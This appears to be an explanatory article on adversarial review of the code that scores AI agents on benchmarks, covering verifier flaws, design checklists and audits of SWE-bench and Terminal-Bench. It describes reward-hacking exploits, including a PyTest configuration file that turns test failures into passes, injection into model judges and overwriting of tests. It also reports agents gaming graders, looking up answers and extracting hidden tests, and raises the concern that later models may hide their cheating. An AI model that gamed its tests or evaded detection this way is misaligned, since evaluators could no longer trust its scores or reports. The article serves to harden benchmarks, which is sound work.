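# Adversarial review of the code that scores AI agents, before it is used

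## What is a scoring harness, and how can an agent pass without doing the task?

Adversarial review of a test for AI agents is a search, by people or models, for ways to cheat the test before anyone relies on its scores. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or browse the web over many steps towards a goal. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a program that scores each attempt, and the scores influence which models people choose, fund and deploy. Similar programs assign rewards in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Both uses depend on a high score meaning that the agent did the task, but sometimes a flaw in the scoring program lets an agent score well without doing it.

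### One scored run

A run starts with a task, which consists of an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to fix a bug, and a condition for success. The agent gets a workspace, usually a container (an isolated software environment that behaves like a small separate computer), with the files and tools it needs. It works there until it submits a result, which may be code edits, a text answer or the final state of the machine. Then the *verifier* decides whether the agent did the task. A verifier can be a suite of tests, a script that inspects a database, or another language model with a list of criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome to check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

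The *scoring harness* is all the code and setup that runs the task and turns the result into a score. It includes the verifier, the container and any files in it, the network rules, and the code that adds up the verdicts. The *agent scaffold* is the software that lets a model act by passing its commands to the tools and the results back to the model. Many writers call both a "harness", while Anthropic calls them the "evaluation harness" and the "agent harness". A score always applies to a model and its scaffold together, but any agent run on a scoring harness can exploit its flaws.

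### How a submission could rewrite its own results

SWE-bench, perhaps the best-known benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and returns a patch, which is a list of edits. A human developer has already fixed each bug, and the fix comes with tests. *UTBoost* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's rigour, describes the two types of test the verifier uses. Some failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass.

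According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the scoring harness applies the patch to the project's code in a container and runs the tests there. The tests print their results to a log. A parser, a small program written for each project, reads the log to find which tests passed. The harness counts the task as "resolved" if all the required tests passed.

The obvious way to cheat is to edit the tests. To prevent this, the harness restores the test files that belong to the original fix before grading. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found five models altering test code on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-screened subset of 500 tasks, but the reset made every attempt fail.

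But the reset covers only the files on its list. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a patch can get around it by adding a new file. PyTest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads a certain kind of configuration file if it finds one in the project, and such a file can change how PyTest reports results. If a patch adds one that isn't on the list, the reset leaves it in place, and it turns each failure into a pass before the result reaches the log. The parser then reads a log that looks normal. Wang and colleagues report that this method, which took nine lines, passes almost all of SWE-bench's tasks without fixing any bugs.

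In security work, one part of a system "trusts" another when it acts on that part's output without checking it.

| Part of the scoring harness | What it trusted | Could the patch alter that? |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The parser's verdict on each test | Indirectly, through the log |
| Log parser | The text that the test run printed | Yes, once PyTest had loaded the new file |
| PyTest | Configuration files in the project | Yes, by adding one |
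| Reset step | A list of files from the original fix | No, but the list did not cover new files |

Each part worked as its programmers intended. The mistake was to put the submission in the same container as the program that reported on it, and then to trust that program's report. Wang and colleagues found similar mistakes in many other benchmarks and sort the flaws into eight classes.

*Verifier separation* means grading in a clean environment that the agent cannot alter and that receives only named output files. SWE-bench only partly achieves this. It accepts only the text of a patch, so grading need not happen in the agent's workspace, but a patch can include any file, and the test program runs what the patch includes. Some of this is unavoidable with bug fixes, since nobody can test a fix without running it, but a designer can keep the program that records the results out of the fix's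 reach.

Researchers wrote the nine-line file by hand, based on a published complaint about another model's cheating. It proves that the flaw existed, not that agents exploit it in practice. In the most similar case in CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o3 tried during an ordinary evaluation to plant a start-up file that would make the tests load a newer, already repaired copy of the code, but this never worked. CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed other cases.

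### Reward hacks, cheating developers and honest mistakes

In a *reward hack*, an agent earns the score without doing the task, using only the access that a normal run gives it. An *exploit* is a specific method that gets a reward hack past a verifier. Neither term implies anything about the model's intent. CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intent matters to whether a measurement is valid. A loophole spoils the result whether or not the instructions forbade it, and it also penalises models that keep to the spirit of the task.

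CAISI's logs contain two kinds of case in which an agent passed without doing the task. The first is what CAISI calls grader gaming. In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, and the scoring system checks whether the server shows the intended effect, such as no longer responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it went down, and passed. The second is solution contamination, in which the agent gets the answer in a way that would not be possible in the real situation. Cybench consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions, many with solutions online. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 looked up the answer to a puzzle, and one in which o3 did. The answers were correct, so the Cybench verifier made no error. The fault was in the open internet connection, which a review of only the verifier's code would have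 missed.

Cheating by the developer who submits the agent is a separate problem. The developer controls the scaffold and can put the right answers in it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases from *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* because the verifier sees correct work, so no repair to it can stop them. A maintainer writing for SWE-bench (2025) compared all submissions with the human developers' fixes, ignoring comments, and found that on SWE-bench Verified an average of 6.7% of patches contained the original fix word for word. One submission reached 78.7%, but it held 2,236 patches instead of 500. The rate among the 500 that counted was 3.2%, so the maintainer attributed the anomaly to an upload error. SWE-bench now plans to query any submission above 20%, though a developer who rewords the copied fixes would pass this check.

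Verifiers can also be wrong when nobody cheats. They can pass work that doesn't do the task (a *false accept*) or fail work that does (a *false reject*). *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took passing SWE-bench patches from three coding tools and ran all of each project's tests on them, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. On average, 7.8% of the patches were wrong. For false rejects, Anthropic cites a pattern found by an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, so an agent can fail by saving a correct script somewhere else.

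Adversarial review mainly looks for false accepts, because cheating succeeds only when the verifier accepts work it should reject. Reviewers also have to check for false rejects, since a verifier that rejects everything can't be cheated but is useless.

### The vocabulary of an attack

The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to cheat that earn the target score, should therefore be reported with the *legitimate pass rate*, the share of real attempts at the task that the verifier accepts. An attack success rate means little unless readers know who attacked, what the attacker could see, and whether the rate counts attempts or tasks. When Zhong and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro attack 77 Terminal-Bench tasks three times each, 39.2% of the attempts passed, but at least one attempt passed on 55.8% of the tasks. Across their Terminal-Bench attacks, a language model acting as judge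 classed 10.0% of the passing attempts as genuine solutions rather than cheating.

Studies differ in what the attacker can see. In a *blind attack*, the attacker sees the task but not the verifier's code, which is normally an agent's position during an evaluation. In a *source-aware attack*, the attacker can read the verifier's code but not change it. This extra access helps the reviewer approximate what a cleverer or luckier agent might find later. In a *hinted attack*, someone tells the attacker about a publicly reported exploit. Designers should not count on the verifier staying secret. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying to understand the scorer more than to get the answers.

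In an *attack-and-repair loop*, one model tries to exploit a verifier, another repairs it, and a check confirms that real solutions still pass. The loop repeats until the attacks fail or the budget runs out.

### Why not simply watch the runs?

Evaluators keep transcripts, the complete records of what an agent did, and a person or another model can read them for signs of cheating. Wang and colleagues give reasons to think this does not work well enough to replace review beforehand. Monitoring can reveal a flaw only after an agent has used it, by which time the score may be public or the training run may have rewarded the behaviour. It also costs money on every run, while a flaw in the shared parts of a harness has to be found only once. Monitoring is unreliable too, and Wang and colleagues cite studies in which monitors missed reward hacks or in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect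 what it was doing.

Wang and colleagues offer their own review tool, so I would expect them to press these points. I think the point about timing is the hardest to answer, because it holds even for a perfect monitor. Clean transcripts show that these agents did not cheat on these runs, but not that the next model won't. Cheating can also be common. Zhong and colleagues cite a count by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, which found that o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks.

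Still, monitoring shows what agents actually did, whereas review shows only what an attacker could do. CAISI learned from its logs that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, while attempts were much more common. Agents also find flaws that nobody thought to look for. CAISI discovered that a configuration file contained the answer to one Cybench puzzle only because agents had found it there. Reviewers learn what to attack largely from such incidents; Wang and colleagues compiled their eight classes from past reward hacks. A review is also limited by the reviewer's skill, so some exploits will survive it, and only monitoring can then catch them.

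### Three measurements of one model

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much can depend on this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then works out the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time.

METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to leak information about the hidden tests. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding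 them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 24, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Marking a cheating run as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, while marking it as a success credits work that nobody saw. METR judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

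Closing the loopholes beforehand would not have removed all the doubt. METR also counts strategies that the task disallows as cheating, even if they exploit no bug in the harness, and it believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. But each exploit a reviewer closes turns some ambiguous runs into clear successes or failures. Otherwise, those runs have to be sorted afterwards, and METR is uneasy about how long that will work. It found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour mildly reassuring, since it suggests that worse tendencies would also be visible. If later models showed much less visible cheating, METR writes, it could become more concerned, because they may have learned to evade detection, and an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish that from a real drop in cheating.

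## What do design checklists ask, and what can they prevent?

Before any agent runs, a designer can look for loopholes by working through a list of known mistakes. Two research groups have published such lists for agent benchmarks. The Agent-Eval Checklist, by Wang and colleagues, deals almost entirely with cheating. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers honest mistakes.

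### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes by looking for the cause of each published reward hack, as a security engineer would. Their paper gives an example of each class.

| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared environment | SWE-bench runs the agent's patch and the tests in one container, so a file in the patch can change the reported results. |
| Reachable answers | The public code of NetArena, a network-management benchmark, includes 5,000 questions with their answers. |
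| Running the agent's input | In the database tasks of AgentBench, a general agent benchmark, the grader runs certain answers as program code. |
| Injection into a model judge | WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off, so an answer can pose as grading instructions. |
| Weak string matching | On many WebArena tasks the verifier accepts a reply that has the right answer anywhere in it, so one long list of numbers and common words passes. |
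| Gaps in scoring logic | In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, a crash during scoring produces no score, and later code doesn't treat that as a failure. |
| Trusting output the agent can alter | FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, reads the reward from a file that the agent could have written beforehand. |
| Excess permissions | AgentBench's database container has administrator rights and access to the software that controls the host machine's containers. |

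The classes overlap, and SWE-bench fits two of them. Wang and colleagues use the nine-line SWE-bench file as their example of a shared environment, but in their list of each benchmark's main flaw, they put SWE-bench under trusting output the agent can alter.

Some flaws do harm only in combination. Open internet access may not matter if nothing useful is online, and excess permissions rarely break a benchmark alone. In AgentBench, however, the grader runs the agent's answer as code, and the container's permissions could give that code control of the host machine.

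### Thirty checks in seven categories

Wang and colleagues turned the classes into 30 checks, which they describe as yes-or-no questions but write as instructions, such as "Run evaluation code outside the agent's container or VM." (A VM, or virtual machine, is more strongly isolated than a container.) That is one of six *isolation* checks, which guard against shared environments, answers the agent can reach, and trust in output the agent can alter. Designers should also keep reference answers out of the agent's files, make test files read-only, and copy the agent's work out of its environment before inspecting it.

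*Input handling* has four checks against running the agent's input. The grader should read an answer as plain data, reject it if it has the wrong format, and never execute it. *Judge robustness* has five checks against injection. Designers should separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions, remove anything that looks like an instruction, make the judge reply in a fixed format, and compare its verdict with simple rules where possible. *Scoring robustness* has five checks for weak string matching. One is to test the matching code on answers that should fail. Another, which applies beyond string matching, is "Do not silently exclude failed or crashed tasks from the denominator." Otherwise an agent could raise its average by crashing on the tasks it finds hard.

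*Evaluation logic*, which covers gaps in scoring logic, has only three checks, but one of them probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any on the list. The designer runs a "null agent", which submits empty responses, on every task. Any task that gives it more than zero has a flaw. *Sandbox permissions* has five checks against excess permissions. They call for no administrator rights by default, no control over other containers, and internet access only to the sites a task needs.

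The two checks under *adversarial testing* have no class of their own. One is to go through the scoring code and ask of every input, "what if the agent controlled this?" The other is to attack the whole pipeline, from setup to final score. Both are instructions to carry out an adversarial review, and how much they achieve depends on who follows them. A tick beside "attack the pipeline" could mean an afternoon's work or a month's, whereas a tick beside the null-agent check means much the same whoever ticked it.

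### A checklist for honest mistakes as well

Zhu and colleagues based their checklist on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies had used, on published faults in such benchmarks, and on their own experience as designers. They separate two conditions for a valid score. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post that introduces it. Ten concern task validity, and 20 concern outcome validity, grouped by grading method so that designers can skip those that don't apply. The other 13 are about reporting, such as whether the designers publish confidence intervals and human results.

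Under the "if and only if" standard, false rejects are as serious as false accepts, so the checklist includes items that Wang and colleagues leave out, such as naming the software versions the agent should use and freezing the environment on release. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, failed the freezing item because some of its tasks relied on live websites. Those sites had changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 percentage points.

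The older checklist is less specific about cheating, though. For a model judge, it has one item on accuracy and another under which the judge should be "designed to resist adversarial inputs and reward hacking", but it doesn't explain how to do that. Wang and colleagues' five checks on judges supply much of the missing detail.

Zhu and colleagues scored ten popular benchmarks by hand, giving one point for each item a benchmark met, and then ran experiments to confirm the problems they had found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the flaws were large:

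- τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of its airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse. The verifier mainly checked that the database had not changed, so an agent that did nothing passed all of them. A real agent based on GPT-4o solved 35% of the airline tasks.
- SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive in the agent's file system. Nobody needed the password to list the files or overwrite them, so an agent could replace the tests and score 100%.
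- KernelBench tests whether a model can write fast, correct code for graphics processors. Its verifier ran the code on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which inflated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- A model judge in WebArena accepted an answer of 45 plus 8 minutes where the right answer was 63.

One run of the null agent, which takes little compute, would have exposed the τ-bench flaw. Zhu and colleagues include a reporting item for this kind of baseline. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, met it, by publishing results for a search engine.

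### What changed in CVE-Bench

The best evidence that a checklist can improve a benchmark comes from CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web servers through known vulnerabilities. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang revised it using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and two of their repairs had measurable effects (*CVE-Bench v2.0*).

In some tasks the agent has to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The old verifier checked only whether anything had contacted that server. In pilot runs, an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been hard for it, and the designers found that it was reaching the server directly over a network the containers shared. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks and cut agents' success rates by up to 10%.

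In another group of tasks, the agent extracts data from a database by making the database pause and timing its replies. The old verifier looked for a pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by placing the command in a part of a query that never ran. Agents must now extract the contents of a particular column. The change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points. The designers also repaired two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one that had let attackers open the administrator's page without a password.

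The checklist paper and the post about the new version credit different checklist items for the same repairs. For the forbidden server, the paper names the item on having an automatic solution for every task, while the post names the one on inspecting odd results in pilot runs. I find the post's account more convincing, because somebody found the flaw by looking into why a weak agent had done suspiciously well. A designer who only checked the code against a list might not have noticed that the containers shared a network.

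Zhu, Kellermann and Kang also helped write the checklist, so the result shows what it can do when used by people who helped create it, on code they know well. The falls in success rates show how much the known loopholes had inflated those rates, but not how many loopholes remain. None of the published changes is aimed at the trick CAISI found, in which GPT-4o flooded the server with data, although CAISI was running its own private version of the benchmark.

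### Answers that agents reach during a test

NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, treats access to solutions during a test as a separate problem from test questions appearing in a model's training data. Using a benchmark newer than the model keeps its questions out of the training data, but an agent with internet access can still look up answers while it works, as GPT-5 did on Cybench.

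CAISI had left internet access on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks needed. On two tasks, o3 found a newer version of the project online and solved the task by reading how its developers had fixed the bug. Wang and colleagues advise designers to restrict internet access to the sites a task needs, but that would not have fully prevented this. One of the ways o3 got the newer code was through the package index, the online library from which agents install software, and the task needed that site. Installing the software in advance and then cutting the connection would block that route too.

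The agent's workspace can also contain solutions. A software project usually includes a history of every change, and if the benchmark's designers don't trim it, it may extend past the bug's fix. CAISI saw Anthropic's Opus 4 find a later change to related tests this way, though never the fix itself. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and found that confirmed cheating clustered around a few weak points, especially project histories that contained the reference solution. A designer who has deleted the answer file may forget about the history and report in good faith that the agent has no access to the answers.

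CAISI suggests that designers share solutions only on request, or make them hard for automated programs to collect, and that evaluators publish transcripts and settings so that others can spot cheating. The advice on solutions conflicts a little with Zhu and colleagues' checklist, which gives credit for publishing the data and the harness. Designers can reconcile the two by publishing the harness and keeping some of the tasks private, which the checklist also gives credit for. NIST has since drafted broader advice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on it until the end of March 2026.

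### Trying the questions on an invented harness

Suppose a company wants to test agents on bookkeeping. The agent gets 40 invoices from five suppliers and must submit a spreadsheet with the total for each supplier, plus a short note about any invoice that arrived twice. The grading script and the correct totals are in a folder in the agent's container. The script accepts a total if the right number appears anywhere in the spreadsheet. It pastes the note into a prompt for a model judge, and if the judge fails to reply, the note gets full marks.

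| Flaw in the invented harness | Agent-Eval Checklist | Agentic Benchmark Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the correct totals | Catches it | Catches it |
| The right number counts anywhere in the spreadsheet | Catches it | Catches it |
| The note goes into the judge's prompt unmarked | Catches it, with remedies | Catches it in general terms |
| No reply from the judge means full marks | Catches it | Catches it, under handling of failed services |
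| Opening the spreadsheet runs its formulas | Depends on the reviewer | Probably misses it |
| Each supplier's latest invoice shows the balance to date | Misses it | Might catch it in pilot runs |
| The instructions don't say whether totals include tax | Misses it | Catches it |

Either checklist would have prevented the first four flaws, which are also the easiest for an agent to exploit. Suppose the designer now fixes them by moving the script and the correct totals to a separate container that receives only the spreadsheet and the note, and by having the script compare each total with the right cell.

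The designer then reaches the checks on input handling. The script seems to pass because it has no command that executes text as code. But spreadsheets can contain formulas, some programs calculate them on opening, and a formula can fetch a value from another file. If the grading program allows this, a submitted formula could copy the correct total from the file beside the script, and the comparison would succeed. A reviewer who asks "what if the agent controlled this?" about the spreadsheet can find the problem, but only if they know what formulas can do.

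The balance on the latest invoice allows a different sort of shortcut, because an agent could copy five numbers and never add anything up. No answer file has leaked, and a hurried bookkeeper might do the same, so this counts as cheating only if the company wanted to know whether agents can read and add up 40 invoices. None of the 30 checks covers it, but Zhu and colleagues recommend investigating surprising results from pilot runs, and a weak agent with perfect totals might make the designer suspicious.

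The unclear instruction about tax causes the opposite problem, since a careful agent can fail because it read the task in a reasonable way. Zhu and colleagues' items on task setup cover ambiguity, but Wang and colleagues had little reason to include it in a list about reward hacks.

### When a "yes" is wrong

Zhu and colleagues published a reason for every mark they gave, so others can check those marks against later discoveries. Four of the ten benchmarks they marked were among the ten that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2026 with BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for the eight classes of flaw. BenchJack earned near-perfect scores on all four without doing the tasks.

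| Benchmark | Isolated from the answers? (Zhu and colleagues) | Free of known vulnerabilities? (Zhu and colleagues) | Main flaws in the later attack (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes | Trusting output the agent can alter |
| MLE-bench | Yes | Yes | Reachable answers, gaps in scoring logic |
| OSWorld | Yes | Yes | Trusting output the agent can alter |
| WebArena | Yes | No | Reachable answers, weak string matching |

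Later attacks contradict the marks for isolation on MLE-bench and WebArena, and the marks for vulnerabilities on three of the four benchmarks. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, also got a yes for both isolation and vulnerabilities, and CAISI's agents later found a solution in one of its configuration files. The benchmarks may have changed in between, or the evaluators may have set them up differently, so some of the yes marks may have been right at the time.

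Still, the published reasons show that a yes can rest on weak evidence. For the item on vulnerabilities, the usual reason was that the reviewers had found none, which could reflect a limited search as well as a sound benchmark. KernelBench passed this item even though the same report failed it on isolation because an agent's code could read the correct results from memory. SWE-Lancer failed both items for a comparable fault. If the people who wrote a checklist can apply it this unevenly, a designer who is keen to release a benchmark will probably do no better.

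### Old incidents and new work

Both lists were built from mistakes people had already noticed. Wang and colleagues confirmed by hand that their eight classes cover every incident they reviewed, but this was guaranteed because they built the classes from those incidents. BenchJack then sorted all 219 flaws it reported into the eight classes, but it had used the same classes to guide its search. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not be exhaustive and that more capable agents may bring problems it doesn't cover.

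Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, found some evidence that broad categories last. As newer models reached new weak points, most of these fit categories already in the scheme that Luo and colleagues had devised. Broad categories probably last longer than specific checks, because a category such as "the grader relies on something the agent can change" will also cover exploits that nobody has thought of yet. However, broad questions are harder to answer correctly.

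A harness can also become less safe even if nobody changes it. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, Luo and colleagues confirmed cheating on 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and on 73% for the later Fable 5. They warn that the runs did not all use the same settings, so the comparison is only descriptive. Still, a designer who checks off an item because no current agent would exploit a particular loophole could be wrong after the next model release.

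Wang and colleagues point out that the work of applying a checklist grows with the number of benchmarks, because each new benchmark and each revision needs another pass through all the questions. This seems right, at least for some of the checks. A reviewer has to read the shared scoring code only once per version, and a program can run the null agent on every task. Checks that need judgement on each task, such as whether its permissions are necessary, take the most work. WebArena has 812 tasks and NetArena has 5,030.

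### Do checklists reduce cheating?

Nobody appears to have measured whether agents exploit benchmarks less when the designers used a checklist, but designers have begun to report how their benchmarks compare with one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes AGENT4SCI, in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, and assesses it against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in an appendix. The final design closes shortcuts found in pilot runs. A separate agent computes the scores on test data that the working agent can't reach, and another checks each run for signs of gaming. The main gap the designers acknowledge is the lack of a human baseline. These precautions are sensible, but the designers assessed their own benchmark, and nobody has compared it with a version built without the checklist.

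Apart from the before-and-after figures for CVE-Bench, the closest thing to a test of the checklist comes from Wang and colleagues' ten benchmarks. Those that already had strong isolation, fixed scoring rules and structured output were much easier to secure after an attack than those in which the agent and the grader shared a process. The checklist recommends strong isolation and structured output, and partly covers fixed scoring rules, so this pattern supports its content. It doesn't show that giving designers the checklist leads them to build harnesses with these properties.

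To measure what a checklist prevents, two teams would have to build harnesses for the same tasks, one with the checklist and one without, and the same attacker would have to test both with the same budget. Counting how often agents cheat in ordinary use would not be enough, because the rate depends so much on the model. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell from 73% with Fable 5 to 11% with Fable 5.1, and most of that drop remains when comparing only tasks that both models passed.

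## What do human reviewers find when they examine scoring code?

In a human review of a benchmark task, someone reads the verifier, tries to pass the task without doing the work, reads transcripts of runs that passed, and asks a second person to check the conclusions. Benchmark teams rarely publish how they do this, but Ivan Bercovich, who has contributed to Terminal-Bench and reviewed its tasks since August 2025, has written two guides based on that work.

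### What each step can reveal

Reviewers mostly compare the verifier with the instruction and the task author's reference solution. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, checks that solution for inside knowledge. If it goes straight to the answer without first running commands to diagnose the problem, the task author probably relied on something the agent can't know. In his invoice example, the task author invents both the typing errors and the method for cleaning them up, so that method is bound to work, but another sensible one may fail. Reviewers also find tests for things the instruction doesn't ask for, such as whether a particular software library is present. These flaws all cause false rejects. To find false accepts, reviewers check what the agent can access. In Terminal-Bench, the agent can generally access anything copied into the container when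 it is built, but the tests are added just before grading.

Reviewers can test whether a suspected weakness works in practice by trying to pass without doing the task. Bercovich suggests running a "please hack" version of every task before release and studying what the agents do with it. He also suggests showing agents the names of the tests to see whether they do better than expected. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) grew out of this sort of work, after Bercovich and his colleagues reviewed tasks for one benchmark and noticed that an agent could get past more than 15% of the verifiers. When a hack succeeds, Bercovich advises reviewers in his second guide, *Good Benchmarks* (2026), to work out whether the weakness belongs to one task or to the harness, where it would affect every task. He also advises running the normal solution again after the repair, because a repair can make a task impossible.

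Reading transcripts can reveal that an agent passed without doing the work, or failed because a test was unfair. Bercovich runs agents in batches of five and looks for what their failures have in common. He becomes suspicious when several agents give the same wrong answer, or when a tiny edit to the instruction changes the pass rate a lot. He thinks a person still has to do some of this reading. Model judges can be too strict, and one called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three metres.

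The second reader should notice what the author takes for granted, so choosing the right person matters. In an earlier generation of Terminal-Bench, the organisers assigned reviewers at random. These reviewers had built tasks and could tidy up other people's, but they often couldn't tell whether the underlying idea was sound. Bercovich now wants a reviewer who could solve the task and has also built one. When a reviewer calls an instruction incomplete and the author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field, he asks the author to cite an authoritative source. Another way to settle the disagreement is to add the detail to the instruction. If the task then becomes very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew that detail.

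This advice comes from experience, and Bercovich doesn't count how many flaws each step caught. For numbers, one has to look at particular reviews.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release

Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out in November 2025, partly because users had found faults in the first version. One task required a video from YouTube, whose defences against bots kept changing, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, wrote that "substantial manual and LM-assisted verification" went into every task, but gave no figures.

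That work included an adversarial review. Zhong and colleagues report that the team gave an exploit-seeking agent one attempt during the audit of the tasks, and people then read the transcripts. This division of labour makes sense, since the agent comes up with the attacks and the reader decides whether a pass was a cheat or an honest solution. But the reader can only judge what the agent tried. Judging by Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks on Terminal-Bench, a single attempt would have missed about three in ten of the tasks that three attempts exposed.

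The review left some exploits in place. Zhong and colleagues later found 13 of the 89 tasks hackable. After users reported cheating and reward hacking, Terminal-Bench began requiring transcripts for every passing run on its leaderboard. The maintainers proposed repairs to 22 tasks, and according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), an improved release revised 28 after community review. Not all of these repairs concerned cheating. Alex Shaw, who announced version 2.0 with Mike Merrill, told Snorkel AI, a data company, that it was "a relatively difficult benchmark to reward-hack". That may be true for agents trying to do the tasks, but the claim is harder to defend for agents told to cheat.

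### Two audits of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers independently examining each one. They removed problems with vague descriptions, tests that rejected correct fixes, or environments that made tests fail for no good reason, which left 500 problems.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified again in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in about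 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

Most of these flaws make the verifier reject right answers. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function by name, so a correct fix failed unless it happened to use the name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

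The 82 problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the engineers did not re-examine the other 362. They chose problems that a strong model often failed, which helped them find false rejects but was a poor way to find false accepts, since overly lenient verifiers show up on problems that models pass. In 2025, researchers found some false accepts by running each project's full tests on SWE-bench patches that had passed.

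Strict tests can also unfairly raise the score of a model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release history. Someone who had not seen the project's later history would probably fail that test. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

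### SWE-bench Pro and the lenient verifiers

The recommendation lasted until July 2026. By then, the best models' success rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that began with an automated filter, which read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Codex agents, which could run the tests and inspect the project, then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They had to form their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they could consult the automated analysis, a sensible precaution against simply agreeing with it.

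The agents and their supervising researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Unlike the February audit, this one found errors in both directions. Strict tests and incomplete descriptions again caused correct solutions to be rejected, but some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about these lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI takes this to mean that the agents undercounted them. That seems likely, but there was no independent answer key, and the engineers were generally more willing to call a task broken.

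The engineers in both audits judged whether each task and its tests matched. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone trying to cheat, and neither report lists a flaw like the one that lets an added configuration file make nearly every SWE-bench task pass. That flaw is in how the harness runs the tests, so an engineer could read every task carefully and still miss it.

### A review of tasks that only looked hard

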